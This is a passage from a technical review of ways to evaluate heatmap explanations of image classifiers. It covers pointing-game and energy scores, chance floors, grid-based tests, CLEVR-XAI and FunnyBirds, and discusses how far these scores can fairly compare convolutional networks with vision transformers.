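With Grad-CAM++, ConvNeXt scored higher than both transformers on all five sets, and the convolutional group fell behind only because ResNet50 scored very low. With Integrated Gradients, the two convolutional networks differed by about 7 points, while ConvNeXt trailed Swin by only 2. In the versions that used self-supervised pretraining (pretraining without labels), that pretraining also differed across the four architectures, so architecture wasn't the only thing that varied.

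Daroya and colleagues suggest that transformers do better because self-attention gives them a view of the whole image. That is possible, but COSE can't show that a network relies on the highlighted parts. For example, a rule could mark the brightest part of a photograph when the predicted class is "flamingo" and the darkest part when it is "ibis". The marks would flip with the photograph, stay in place under most changes in contrast, and move when the prediction changed. The rule would do well on both halves of COSE while using nothing from the network except its prediction.

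## Localisation scores on photographs: the pointing game and its variants

A heatmap can score well on COSE without falling near the flamingo. Localisation scores measure how well a heatmap matches the region that people have marked as the object. Such outlines exist for many thousands of photographs, and the scores take little computation. *Explaining What Machines See* (2025), a survey of explanation methods for object detectors (networks that find and box each object in a picture), describes the best-known score, the pointing game, as simple, reliable and widely adopted. *Gradient-Skipping Relevance Propagation for Efficient Explainability of Vision Transformers* (Buratti, Marchetti and colleagues, 2026) still uses it to evaluate a new method.

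Researchers mostly use these scores to compare attribution methods on one network. Comparing networks is harder, because changing the network also changes how the method behaves.

### One point per heatmap

*Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2016) introduced the pointing game to test its own method, Excitation Backprop, which passes a signal from the output down through the network. Each neuron divides the signal it receives among the inputs with positive weights, in proportion to each input's activation times its weight. A contrastive version also makes a map for, for example, "not an elephant" and subtracts it from the map for "elephant", which removes what the two maps have in common.

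To play the game, a researcher picks an object category that appears in the photograph, makes a heatmap for it, and finds the brightest point. If that point lies on any marked object of the category, it is a hit. The score is the hit rate for each of the $C$ categories, averaged so that common categories don't dominate:

$$\mathrm{PG}=\frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\frac{\text{hits}_c}{\text{hits}_c+\text{misses}_c}$$

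Zhang and colleagues widened each target by 15 pixels on every side. Without this margin, some maps would have missed targets merely because they were coarse, with only 7 cells along their shorter side. The margin matters most for small objects. A 30 × 30 pixel target grows to 60 × 60, four times the area.

They also recorded how often the exact centre of the photograph would be a hit. Photographers tend to put their subject in the middle, so this baseline does well without a network. To make the game harder, they scored a difficult subset separately, where the object fills less than a quarter of the picture and at least one other category is present. These are some of their results on the 4,952 test images of PASCAL VOC 2007, with the whole set before the slash and the difficult subset after it:

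| Method | CNN-S | VGG-16 | GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of the image | 69.5% / 42.6% | 69.5% / 42.6% | 69.5% / 42.6% |
| Plain gradient | 78.6% / 59.8% | 76.0% / 56.8% | 79.3% / 61.4% |
| Deconvolution | 73.1% / 45.9% | 75.5% / 52.8% | 74.3% / 49.4% |
| Excitation Backprop | 73.7% / 52.9% | 76.9% / 55.1% | 79.3% / 60.4% |
| Contrastive version | 78.7% / 61.7% | 80.0% / 66.8% | 85.1% / 72.3% |

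All three networks are convolutional. Deconvolution is an older method related to the plain gradient. A score of 79% is only 9.5 percentage points above the 69.5% that the centre point gets. Relevance propagation on CNN-S scored 68.1%, slightly below the centre point.

Zhang and colleagues observe that GoogLeNet localises best. It scores highest with three of the four methods in the table, but VGG-16 scores highest with deconvolution. VGG-16 scores lowest with the plain gradient, and CNN-S scores lowest with the other three methods. So even in the paper that introduced the pointing game, the order of the networks depended on the method. Zhang and colleagues also used a separate set of images to choose a different layer of each network for their own maps.

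### Scoring the whole map

The pointing game scores only the brightest point in a heatmap. A heatmap with its peak on a dog and nearly all its remaining brightness on the sofa gets a full score. *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2019) cites earlier work that found the game too forgiving, and uses a variant that counts every point above a threshold.

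The energy pointing game, which *Score-CAM* (2019) introduced, uses the whole map. If $H_i$ is the non-negative score of pixel $i$ and $B$ is the marked region, then

$$\mathrm{EPG}=\frac{\sum_{i\in B}H_i}{\sum_i H_i}$$

*Score-CAM* used boxes as the marked regions. It left out photographs where the object filled more than half the picture, and kept only those with a single box for the class. It also took a high score as a sign of less noise, and *G-CAME* (2023) drew the same conclusion for object detectors. But the formula does not measure how the heatmap's values vary within the box, so a heatmap made of speckle scores 1 if all the speckle lies inside the box, while a smooth blob outside it scores 0.

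The energy score also depends on how the heatmap is rescaled. Suppose a heatmap has a value of 1.05 everywhere on an object that fills 30% of the picture and 0.95 everywhere else. Its energy score is 0.32, barely above the object's share of the picture. Min-max scaling turns the two values into 1 and 0, which raises the score to 1. *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping* (2021) applies min-max scaling before computing the energy. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) divides by the largest absolute value without subtracting the minimum. Energy scores from different papers are therefore hard to compare, even for the same network.

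A stricter alternative asks the heatmap to cover the object. The researcher keeps the pixels above a threshold, draws the tightest box $P$ around them, and compares it with the marked box $B$:

$$\mathrm{IoU}=\frac{|P\cap B|}{|P\cup B|}$$

A value of at least 0.5 usually counts as correct. Zhang and colleagues ran this test on GoogLeNet with about 50,000 ImageNet photographs. Contrastive Excitation Backprop, which had won the pointing game, got the box wrong 57.0% of the time, compared with 38.7% for the ordinary version. The contrastive version tends to mark only the most distinctive part of an object, which is enough to place one point correctly but not to draw a box around the whole object. Since both figures come from the same network, a claim that one heatmap "localises better" is clear only if it names the score used.

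### Chance floors and ceilings

Each score has a chance floor. A random point falls inside a marked region with a probability equal to the region's share of the picture, and a uniform heatmap has the same share of its energy there. Across $N$ photographs the floor is

$$\text{floor}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{|B_n|}{|I_n|}$$

where $|I_n|$ is the area of photograph $n$. Without this number a localisation score is close to meaningless. In *IS-CAM* (2020), for example, six relatives of Grad-CAM on three convolutional networks put between 41.8% and 43.6% of their energy inside the box. If the boxes fill about 40% of the photographs on average, a blank grey map would do almost as well.

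A box around an animal also includes the grass between its legs and whatever is behind its neck. A mask, which marks the object pixel by pixel, leaves these out. *Score-CAM* suggests that masks would be more accurate. In the 1,000 ImageNet-S photographs that Nishankar and colleagues used, the boxes filled 59% of the picture on average and the masks only 18%, so less than a third of the boxed area was object. In an experiment with random points, 61% landed in the box.

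These floors still make the heatmaps look better than they should, because they assume that a map is equally likely to be bright anywhere. If every object lay in the middle of its photograph and filled 18% of it, a fixed map that lit up the central half of the picture would have a mask energy score of 0.18/0.50 = 0.36, twice the floor. Real objects are less consistently central, but the centre point's 69.5% on PASCAL VOC shows that the advantage is large. A network whose maps drift toward the middle will score well, and blurring or zero padding at the borders could cause that drift as easily as the object could.

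Once most maps peak on the object, the pointing game can't separate those that fit the object from those that merely peak on it. *G-CAME* and D-RISE, two methods for object detectors, have fairly close pointing game scores of 98% and 86%, but G-CAME's maps have over 65% of their energy inside the object's box, compared with 18.4% for D-RISE's.

### Thirteen methods on eight networks

The August 2026 benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues is the broadest comparison of this kind. They gave the same 1,000 photographs, at the same size, to ResNet-50 and seven transformers, and applied each of 13 heatmap methods to every network that supported it. They checked whether each map's brightest point fell inside a box and, for six of the methods, also measured the energy inside the mask. Each cell below gives the box score and then the mask score. The floors are about 0.6 and 0.18 respectively.

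| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | Swin-B | PVT-v2 | MaxViT-S | MobileViT | EfficientViT-B1 | EfficientViT-B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.82 / 0.44 | 0.65 / 0.30 | 0.62 / 0.29 | 0.62 / 0.32 | 0.58 / 0.28 | 0.90 / 0.46 | 0.86 / 0.43 | 0.66 / 0.38 |
| Gradient × input | 0.86 / 0.44 | 0.64 / 0.31 | 0.67 / 0.31 | 0.66 / 0.35 | 0.56 / 0.29 | 0.88 / 0.46 | 0.74 / 0.44 | 0.64 / 0.39 |
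| SmoothGrad | 0.97 / 0.46 | 0.85 / 0.40 | 0.79 / 0.37 | 0.92 / 0.43 | 0.70 / 0.38 | 0.92 / 0.44 | 0.92 / 0.43 | 0.92 / 0.45 |
| VarGrad | 0.98 / 0.58 | 0.76 / 0.40 | 0.71 / 0.39 | 0.88 / 0.53 | 0.68 / 0.44 | 0.90 / 0.55 | 0.90 / 0.54 | 0.92 / 0.57 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.98 / 0.58 | 0.93 / 0.56 | 1.00 / 0.51 | 0.84 / 0.43 | 1.00 / 0.60 | 1.00 / 0.55 | 0.70 / 0.39 | 0.55 / 0.27 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.97 / 0.51 | 0.49 / 0.44 | 1.00 / 0.50 | 0.88 / 0.42 | 0.80 / 0.43 | 1.00 / 0.51 | 0.44 / 0.28 | 0.56 / 0.30 |

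ViT-B/16 is the plain vision transformer, and MobileViT mixes convolutions with attention. VarGrad is like SmoothGrad but takes the variance of the noisy gradients instead of their mean.

Grad-CAM has perfect box scores on Swin-B, MaxViT-S and MobileViT, but its mask scores on them are 0.51, 0.60 and 0.55. Although the peak was always inside the box, at least 40% of the map's energy was off the object. No method has a mask score above 0.60 on any network. VarGrad's mask score equals or beats Grad-CAM's on five of the eight networks, and Nishankar and colleagues conclude that much of Grad-CAM's apparent superiority came from scoring against boxes.

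Some maps do poorly on one score and decently on the other, so either score alone would give the wrong impression. Grad-CAM++ on the plain vision transformer has a box score of 0.49, below chance, but a mask score of 0.44, more than twice the floor. Its energy often falls on the object while its highest point is elsewhere.

The remaining seven methods have only box scores. On ResNet-50, four that apply to every network (Integrated Gradients, GradientSHAP, occlusion and LIME) scored between 0.92 and 0.95, and RISE scored 0.82. On MaxViT-S, the same five methods scored between 0.62 and 0.80. On the plain vision transformer, AttnLRP scored 0.83, and attention rollout scored 0.64, hardly better than a random point.

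### Which network wins

Someone proposing Swin-B could use Grad-CAM maps and the box score to claim that it beats ResNet-50 by 1.00 to 0.98. On the same maps, ResNet-50 wins on the mask score by 0.58 to 0.51. ResNet-50 also has the higher box score with nine of the eleven methods that run on both networks, and the higher mask score with all six that have mask scores.

MaxViT-S has a higher mask score than ResNet-50 with Grad-CAM, 0.60 to 0.58, but ResNet-50 scores higher with each of the other five methods, by between 0.08 and 0.16. MobileViT scores higher than ResNet-50 with two of the six methods, lower with three, and the same with Grad-CAM++.

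A tightly focused heatmap is not a reliable sign that the network attends to the object. Grad-CAM's maps are more concentrated for EfficientViT-B2 than for ResNet-50 (0.752 against 0.597), but EfficientViT-B2's mask score is less than half as high.

The clearest conflict is between Swin-B and EfficientViT-B2. Grad-CAM gives Swin-B a lead of 0.24 on the mask score, and VarGrad gives EfficientViT-B2 a lead of 0.18. To see what this implies, suppose each network $f$ really had some share $u_f$ of its evidence on the object, and a method $a$ reported it with an error $e_{a,f}$. The difference between two networks is then

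$$s_{a,1}-s_{a,2}=(u_1-u_2)+(e_{a,1}-e_{a,2})$$

The first bracket is the same for both methods, so their error terms must differ by 0.24 + 0.18 = 0.42. That is more than the gap between any two networks in the table under a single method. Comparing networks this way is valid only if the errors cancel, and here they clearly don't. The sum is a simplification, since "share of the evidence" may have no single correct value, but the two methods would still disagree without it.

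### Do rankings of methods carry over?

Methods rank differently on different networks, so the one that localises best on ResNet-50 may not be the best choice for others. Nishankar and colleagues ranked the methods by box score on each network and computed Spearman's correlation between every pair of networks. The correlation averaged 0.35 (95% interval 0.21 to 0.48), compared with 0.00 for shuffled rankings. Between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2 it was only 0.17, and the six mask scores in the table give a correlation close to zero for the same pair.

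A method's record on convolutional networks is therefore a poor guide to how well it will work on a transformer. Choosing a method by that record also makes comparisons between architectures unfair. Grad-CAM has a good record on ResNets, but it would make EfficientViT look bad for reasons that may have nothing to do with which parts of the image EfficientViT uses.

The benchmark has several limits, most of which Nishankar and colleagues state. They ran the random methods with one seed. The networks range from about 9 million to 88 million parameters, so size could explain part of any difference, and Nishankar and colleagues claim only the direction of the large failures. With eight networks, their test could separate only methods that were far apart in rank. For localisation, the test established little beyond the fact that SmoothGrad does better than the plain gradient and gradient times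 input.

Classification errors can also distort comparisons between networks. Each map explains the predicted class, so if a network mistakes a dog for a sofa, its "sofa" map is scored against the dog's outline. The network can then lose points simply for misclassifying the image. Zhang and colleagues avoided this by using maps for the correct label.

The other concerns the sample size. For PVT-v2, MaxViT-S, MobileViT and the two EfficientViTs, 53 of the 55 box scores are even hundredths, such as 0.62 or 0.88. With 1,000 photographs, about half the scores should be odd hundredths. With 50, all would be even, since each photograph is worth 0.02, and a score of 0.90 would have a standard error of about 0.04. The paper reports 1,000 photographs for every cell, and there may be another explanation, but it would be wise to ignore small differences in these five columns until someone has checked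 the raw results.

### Ties and resolution

The pointing game assumes that a heatmap has one brightest point, but in many heatmaps a region of pixels shares the highest value. LIME and KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP, divide the photograph into patches of similar colour called superpixels and give each patch a single score. The brightest part of the heatmap is then a patch of about a thousand pixels.

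Quantus, a widely used software library, counts a hit if any of the tied pixels lies on the object. That makes the game much easier. If ten tied pixels were scattered at random over a photograph where the object fills 18%, the chance that at least one hit it would be

$$1-(1-0.18)^{10}\approx 0.86$$

A blank map would always get a hit, because every pixel ties for the highest value. Clipping the top 1% of values in a 224 × 224 map also creates a tie, among about 500 pixels.

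*Playing the Network Backward* measured how much these details matter. It tested three networks on 565 ImageNet-S photographs and scored the heatmaps against masks. Each table cell below gives scores for three versions of the pointing game. The first uses the Quantus rule, the second picks one of the tied pixels at random, and the third averages the map over blocks of 16 × 16 pixels before finding the peak, so that all methods are compared at the same resolution.

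| Method | ViT-B/16 | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.361 / 0.361 / 0.382 | 0.738 / 0.738 / 0.812 | 0.556 / 0.556 / 0.630 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.706 / 0.706 / 0.835 | 0.782 / 0.782 / 0.915 | 0.789 / 0.789 / 0.919 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.513 / 0.513 / 0.543 | 0.770 / 0.770 / 0.860 | 0.635 / 0.635 / 0.743 |
| LRP-γ | 0.873 / 0.873 / 0.968 | 0.692 / 0.692 / 0.908 | 0.842 / 0.842 / 0.958 |
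| Grad-CAM | not run | 0.830 / 0.823 / 0.920 | 0.873 / 0.862 / 0.959 |
| LIME | 0.897 / 0.693 / 0.786 | 0.972 / 0.826 / 0.899 | 0.926 / 0.729 / 0.844 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.961 / 0.833 / 0.903 | 0.954 / 0.826 / 0.894 | 0.965 / 0.825 / 0.912 |

LRP-γ is a version of relevance propagation that gives extra weight to positive contributions.

Under the usual rule, LIME and KernelSHAP score highest on every network. Picking a single tied pixel removes most of their advantage; on the plain vision transformer, for example, LIME drops from 0.897 to 0.693. Averaging over cells helps the fine-grained methods, because one stray bright pixel no longer determines the result. LRP-γ on VGG-16, for example, rises from 0.692 to 0.908.

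The common grid also changes the gaps between networks. With LRP-γ, the vision transformer leads VGG-16 by 0.181 under the usual rule and by 0.060 on the common grid. For one version of the paper's own method, the order reverses, from the transformer (0.770), ResNet-50 (0.743) and VGG-16 (0.712) under the usual rule to VGG-16 (0.915), ResNet-50 (0.903) and the transformer (0.899) on the common grid. The three common-grid scores differ by at most about nine photographs, and the method's settings differed between networks, so the result is better evidence that the networks are hard to tell apart than that VGG-16 is best. The common grid isn't entirely neutral either, since its cells coincide with the transformer's 16 × 16 patches.

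With KernelSHAP, the three networks score within about 0.01 of one another on the first two versions of the game and within 0.02 on the third. On mask energy they score 0.565, 0.559 and 0.558. The plain gradient, by contrast, gives VGG-16 twice the transformer's pointing score. Because KernelSHAP uses only a network's inputs and outputs, these results might suggest that the three networks use much the same regions and that the gradient's differences come from the architecture.

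That may be right, but LIME also uses only inputs and outputs, and its single-pixel scores do differ between networks, from 0.693 to 0.826. Both methods also use superpixels computed from the photograph alone, which makes the maps more alike. LIME fills a removed patch with the patch's own average colour, whereas KernelSHAP uses the average colour of the whole image. The choice of method therefore affects whether the networks look different, even among methods that ignore the inside of the network.

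### Comparing heatmaps with human clicks

An outline gives every part of an object equal weight, but a person may recognise a cow more easily from its head than from its flank. Click maps are meant to show which parts people find useful for recognition. In an online game called ClickMe, players painted over the parts of a photograph that they thought would help a computer partner recognise the object, and the partner saw only those parts. A click map is the average over many players.

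*Harmonizing the Object Recognition Strategies of Deep Neural Networks with Humans* (Fel and colleagues, 2022) compared 84 networks by correlating these human click maps with gradient heatmaps from each network. As networks became more accurate on ImageNet, their heatmaps agreed less with the click maps. Fel and colleagues also trained networks to produce heatmaps closer to the click maps, and this improved both the agreement and the accuracy.

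Click maps are a better reference than outlines for checking whether a network uses the same features as people. But the comparison still depends on the gradient, so if a new architecture has a noisier gradient, its measured agreement with people will fall even if it relies on the cow's head as much as the old one did. The training result has a similar weakness, because training rewarded networks for the heatmap itself.

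In 2023 Linsley and colleagues examined where adversarial attacks altered photographs. In more accurate networks, successful attacks fell less on the parts that people found useful. This is closer to evidence of what a network relies on, because the changes altered its output. However, the changes were tiny and deliberately chosen, and a network may respond quite differently when someone covers the cow's head.

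### Context, and the case for localisation scores

The main objection to all these scores is that the background may be valid evidence for a network's classification. *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping* explicitly assumes the opposite, that a dependable map can reasonably be expected to overlap with the object. The car on a road that Petsiuk and colleagues described is a counterexample.

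Zhang and colleagues interpret two similar results differently. Taps and sinks often appear together, and in one photograph the map highlighted the tap instead of the sink, which they count as a failure. In another photograph, the map for "father" was brightest on the child. They treat this as a discovery about what the network had learned, since a man with a child is more likely to be a father. The pointing game would count both maps as misses, though either may correctly show what the network relied on.

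A high score is no more reliable. In *Playing the Network Backward*, one setting of the method controls how strongly the map follows the dominant routes through the network. Changing only that setting, on the same vision transformer, made the maps fall on the object far more, raising the mask energy from 0.461 to 0.723. Three deletion-based scores, used as evidence of faithfulness, changed by 3% or less, and not all in the same direction. The paper states that localisation is not faithfulness and reports settings chosen for each.

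It also gives the best reason for keeping localisation scores, which is that a mask is an external standard that doesn't depend on the network, whereas deleting pixels creates images unlike any the network has seen. Zhang and colleagues add that the pointing game needs little processing of the maps, doesn't require a map to cover the whole object, and doesn't depend on how accurately the network classifies. In ordinary photographs with one large subject, a good classifier probably takes much of its evidence from that subject, so a map that keeps missing it is suspect.

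This defence works best when both heatmaps come from the same network. On EfficientViT-B2, Grad-CAM has a mask score of 0.27 and VarGrad has 0.57. Context can't explain that gap, because both methods describe the same network's behaviour on the same photographs. The scores are a good reason to distrust Grad-CAM there, especially as its peak does no better than a random point. Two different networks, however, may use different amounts of context. To find out whether they do, a researcher would have to change the background and see whether each network's outputs change.

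## Tests in which the right answer is known

The background of an ordinary photograph is hard to change cleanly, so some researchers build images or networks for which they know part of the correct heatmap in advance. Been Kim and colleagues did this with their captioned images of zebras and taxis. Others join photographs into grids, cut some of a network's connections, or render artificial scenes and leave parts out.

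### Grids of photographs

Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2021), in *Convolutional Dynamic Alignment Networks for Interpretable Classifications*, joined nine small photographs of different classes into a 3 × 3 grid. They made a heatmap for each class and measured how much of its positive score fell in that class's cell:

$$s_c=\frac{\sum_{i\in\text{cell }c}A_i^{+}}{\sum_{i}A_i^{+}}$$

$A_i^{+}$ is the score of pixel $i$ if positive, and zero otherwise. This is the grid pointing game, although it uses the whole heatmap, not just the highest point. A perfect map scores 1. A map that spreads its score evenly over $n\times n$ cells scores $1/n^2$, which is 1/9 here.

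The grid avoids two problems with scoring heatmaps against object outlines. Each cell includes the photograph's background, so a heatmap isn't penalised for marking the road beside a car. The position of the correct cell also varies, so a heatmap that always favours the centre gains little.

Suppose a 2 × 2 grid shows a cat, a bus, a guitar and a lighthouse, and the map for "cat" has positive scores of 6, 2, 1 and 1 in the respective cells. The map scores 6/10 = 0.6, compared with 0.25 expected by chance.

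Arias-Duart and colleagues proposed a similar score, called Focus, in 2022. Its grids, or mosaics, have four photographs, two of which belong to the class being explained. If a second cat replaced the guitar and the map stayed the same, the Focus score would be (6 + 1)/10 = 0.7. This is higher than 0.6, but the floor is now 0.5. The map would therefore cover only 40% of the distance from the floor to a perfect score, down from 47%.

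*Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (Fresz, Loercher and Huber, 2024) extends Focus to negative scores. It treats positive scores on the target class as true positives and negative scores on the other photographs as true negatives, so the usual classifier measures apply. Focus becomes precision, and specificity is the true negatives' share of the total absolute scores on the other photographs. If the map above also had a total of −1 on the bus and the lighthouse, its specificity would be 1/(1 + 3) = 0.25, despite its precision of 0.7.

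These scores can still be gamed. Fresz and colleagues note that a map marking only one pixel in the right photograph gets a perfect score but explains almost nothing.

Fresz and colleagues point out that either an unfaithful method or a bad network can produce a low grid score, even when the other is good. In their tests, ResNet50 ranked the class with two photographs first in 63% of the ImageNet mosaics, while VGG11 did so in only 35%. The ranking of methods also changed, with LIME first on precision for ResNet50 but fifth for VGG11. A difference between the networks' Focus scores could therefore mean only that VGG11 had more trouble recognising anything in a mosaic.

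Böhle and colleagues reduced this problem by using the photographs that the network classified most confidently. They also compared all their methods on the same network and photographs, which is the comparison a plain grid supports best.

### Cutting the connections

A plain grid test relies on the assumption that the evidence for a class lies in that class's photograph, which can fail when two photographs look alike. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2023) shows a grid with two breeds of dog, where features of the dog in the lower right affected the score for the dog in the upper left. A heatmap that correctly marked both dogs would lose points. Fresz and colleagues deliberately created the same problem with Bernese and Greater Swiss mountain dogs, and precision was much lower than for cats and sports cars.

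Rao, Böhle and Schiele dealt with this by altering the network, an approach they had introduced in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (2022). They used 2 × 2 grids in three settings:

- In GridPG, the plain grid, the convolutional layers process the whole grid and the network pools the results into one score per class. Any photograph can affect any score.
- In DiFull, each photograph goes through the convolutional layers separately and has its own classification head, the part that turns features into class scores. No photograph can affect another's score.
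- In DiPart, each photograph has its own head, but the convolutional layers still run over the whole grid. Some information can leak across the borders.

In DiFull, the score for the top-left photograph $x_1$ is a function of $x_1$ alone, so

$$\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_2}=\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_3}=\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_4}=0$$

Any score a heatmap gives to the other three photographs is an error, whatever the network has learned. DiFull therefore provides stronger evidence than a plain grid, where we have to assume that the network ignores the other cells. It is also a cleaner test than covering a photograph with grey, because the shape and position of a grey patch can still affect the output.

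Rao and colleagues also tested grids with the same class in the top-left and bottom-right cells. Grad-CAM marked both, even though only one could have affected the output. This happens because Grad-CAM averages the gradient, here over the whole grid. Suppose both cells show butterflies, and a feature map responds to the wings with a value of 8 in each. Its gradient is 1 in the top-left cell and 0 in the other three, so the average is 0.25. Grad-CAM then gives both butterflies 0.25 × 8 = 2, so half the score goes to a photograph that had no effect on the output. Multiplying the gradient by the activation separately in each cell would give 8 and 0.

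Gradient-based methods scored almost perfectly in DiFull, but they could hardly have failed, because the derivative with respect to a disconnected pixel is zero by definition. The test also doesn't check whether a map marks the right things inside the correct cell, so Rao and colleagues call a high score necessary but not sufficient. Relevance propagation did well too, though they show that one could rewrite a network, without changing its outputs, so that some versions of the method highlight pixels with no influence.

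### Comparing methods at the same depth

Grad-CAM usually starts from the final feature maps, so it has much less of the network to explain than a pixel gradient does. Rao and colleagues therefore applied each method at the input, at a middle layer and at the final convolutional layer. To explain a network from a middle layer onward, they treated everything before that layer as preprocessing.

Much of Grad-CAM's advantage disappeared when the methods were compared at the same layer. At the input, Integrated Gradients and input times gradient put positive scores outside the correct cell of a plain grid almost as often as inside it. At the final layer, both did about as well as Grad-CAM, which did badly at earlier layers. The pattern held across seven convolutional networks, from VGG11 to ResNet152. If a paper shows Grad-CAM for one architecture and pixel gradients for another, the difference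 in layer alone could make the first look more focused.

The effect of blurring depended on the architecture. On VGG19, a heavy blur made Integrated Gradients at the input localise better than Grad-CAM at the final layer. Blurring also helped input times gradient on VGG19, but not on a ResNet. Rao and colleagues suspected batch normalisation, a step that recentres and rescales the values passing between layers, which the ResNet has and the standard VGG19 lacks. When they tested a VGG19 with batch normalisation, the benefit of blurring disappeared.

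Their explanation is that recentring values around zero effectively scrambles their signs, so positive contributions no longer collect on the correct photograph when the map is blurred. Batch normalisation, a routine design choice, can therefore determine whether blurring turns a speckled map into a focused one. This result is not evidence that the network with batch normalisation relies on the wrong photograph.

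The grids also offer a better way to choose pictures for a paper. Because the correct cell is always in the same place, Rao and colleagues could sort all of a method's maps by score and average them in groups, from the best 2% to the worst 2%, so that readers can see the failures as well as the successes.

### Objections to grids

A mosaic of four unrelated photographs is unlike anything in the training set, so the network may behave oddly. Fresz and colleagues reply that each photograph keeps its normal size of 224 × 224 pixels, so its local patterns resemble those in the training images. DiFull handles the problem better because it passes each photograph through the convolutional layers separately, so the network never processes the grid as a single image.

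Another objection is that the test is harder to apply to transformers. In a convolutional network, one can separate the photographs by stopping filters from crossing the borders between them. In a plain vision transformer, self-attention mixes the tokens from the first layer on, so a final token in the cat's cell may hold information about the bus. To separate the cells, one would have to block attention between them and give each cell its own class token, which is a much bigger change to the network. Rao and colleagues tested only convolutional networks and left vision transformers to future work.

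DiFull can show whether a heatmap method makes more errors on one convolutional network than on another, which is worth checking before using the method to compare them. It can't show which network relies more on the object, even among convolutional networks, because the researchers decided what each score could depend on. Rao and colleagues also selected photographs separately for each network, keeping those it classified with at least 99% confidence, so one network could be tested on a harder set than another. A fair comparison would test both networks on the same photographs, using only those that both classify confidently, though these may not be typical.

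### Questions about rendered scenes

Rendered scenes let researchers control what an image contains without altering the network. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) uses a task in which a network answers questions about pictures. Its dataset, CLEVR-XAI, has about 140,000 questions and 10,000 scenes, each with 3 to 10 simple solids on a plain grey surface.

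For the question "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?", the correct region is that sphere. A different question about the same scene has a different correct region, so a method that outlines every object will do badly. The grey surface is the same in every scene and contains no useful information, which removes the usual worry that a model may be using the background to answer.

Arras and colleagues score the maps in two ways. Mass accuracy is the same measure as the energy pointing game. Rank accuracy is the fraction of the $K$ highest-scoring pixels that lie inside the region, where $K$ is the number of pixels in the region. Suppose a sphere covers 100 pixels with a score of 1 each, one stray pixel elsewhere has a score of 100, and all other pixels score 0. Mass accuracy is 0.5, but rank accuracy is 0.99. Reporting both would show that the map finds the sphere and that a single outlier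 lowers its mass accuracy.

The correct region is less certain for harder questions. If the question is how many objects are to the left of the grey cube, the region could include only the cube or also the objects to be counted. Arras and colleagues made three versions of the region for such questions because they saw no unique way to define it. Even with the tiny sphere, the marked region shows only what the question is about, and a network could reasonably also use neighbouring objects to judge the sphere's size.

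They tested ten methods on one network and reported the best-scoring variant of each. This is a fair way to compare methods, because each is judged at its best. The results give no evidence about architectures, and scores from a second network would be hard to compare with these unless it answered the questions about as well as the first.

### Birds with removable parts

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023), in *FunnyBirds*, measured which parts of an image each network used. They designed 50 species of cartoon bird, each with a unique combination of beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail. The software can redraw the same scene without the beak, leaving no grey hole in the picture. They also removed parts at random in half of the training images, so that training included birds with missing parts. When a training bird could belong to several species, they counted all of them as valid answers.

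The importance of part $p$ is the fall in the class score when it disappears:

$$d_p=S_c(x)-S_c(x\text{ without }p)$$

They add up the heatmap's scores on each part and compare the ranking of these sums with the ranking of the $d_p$, using Spearman's correlation $\rho$. Over $N$ images, the correctness score is

$$\text{correctness}=\frac12+\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\rho_n$$

A map unrelated to the network's behaviour would score 0.5 on average. Suppose the network depends most on the beak, then the tail, wings, eyes and feet. A map that swaps the beak and the wings has a correlation of 0.6, which gives a score of 0.8.

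A second test checks whether the map changes with the class. It uses two other species that each share a different pair of parts with the bird in the picture. The map for each species should favour the pair it shares with the bird. The chance score is again 0.5.

The table shows correctness before the slash and the class test after it:

| Method | VGG16 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 / 0.92 | 0.59 / 0.98 | 0.65 / 0.91 |
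| RISE | 0.73 / 0.83 | 0.56 / 0.61 | 0.79 / 0.75 |
| Input × gradient | 0.55 / 0.69 | 0.54 / 0.80 | 0.51 / 0.67 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.75 / 0.93 | 0.55 / 0.78 | 0.70 / 0.48 |

No network has the most accurate maps with every method. The vision transformer leads on correctness with RISE, and VGG16 leads with the other three. In the class test, Grad-CAM does very well on VGG16 but no better than chance on the transformer. Comparing those two networks with Grad-CAM therefore means comparing a fairly informative map with one that barely distinguishes between species.

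Hesse and colleagues found that VGG16's heatmaps scored better overall than ResNet-50's with every method they ran on both networks. But all three networks classified at least 98% of the birds correctly, and removing a background object almost never lowered their scores by 5% or more. ResNet-50's poorer heatmaps therefore don't mean that it relied on the background.

Some of the gaps between networks are also small compared with the variation between training runs. With Integrated Gradients, the transformer's correctness differed by 0.031 between two runs, which is more than the 0.02 separating it from VGG16. VGG16's 0.08 lead over ResNet-50 is harder to explain this way, though two runs per network are very few.

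FunnyBirds allows comparisons between models, according to the 2024 benchmark by Hesse and colleagues. It compares each heatmap with the reactions of its own network, and a correlation between rankings doesn't improve simply because a network is more confident. But this comparison shows how well the maps describe each network. To find out which network relies more on the beak, one can remove the beak without using a heatmap.

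The measured importance of a part can be too low. If a bird's tail and wings are each enough to identify the species, removing only one may change nothing, and both will look unimportant. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that removing one part at a time assumes the parts act separately, but they accept this because a heatmap also gives each part its own score.

A more general objection is that cartoon birds are much simpler than photographs. Hesse and colleagues compare their set to a laboratory experiment and argue that methods should at least explain networks in these controlled conditions. They also tried realistic backgrounds and textured parts, which made little difference because the networks learned to ignore them. They recommend testing on photographs as well.

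This is a good argument for using the birds to test methods. The birds are a weaker guide to how architectures behave on photographs, because their backgrounds contain no clue to the species. They are therefore unlikely to reveal that a network would rely heavily on pasture to recognise a cow.

### Networks built to be explainable

Some networks are designed so that a heatmap follows directly from their own computation. A BagNet examines small patches of the image separately, each 33 × 33 pixels in the FunnyBirds tests. It applies the same linear classifier to the features $\phi(x_p)$ of every patch and averages the results over the $P$ patches:

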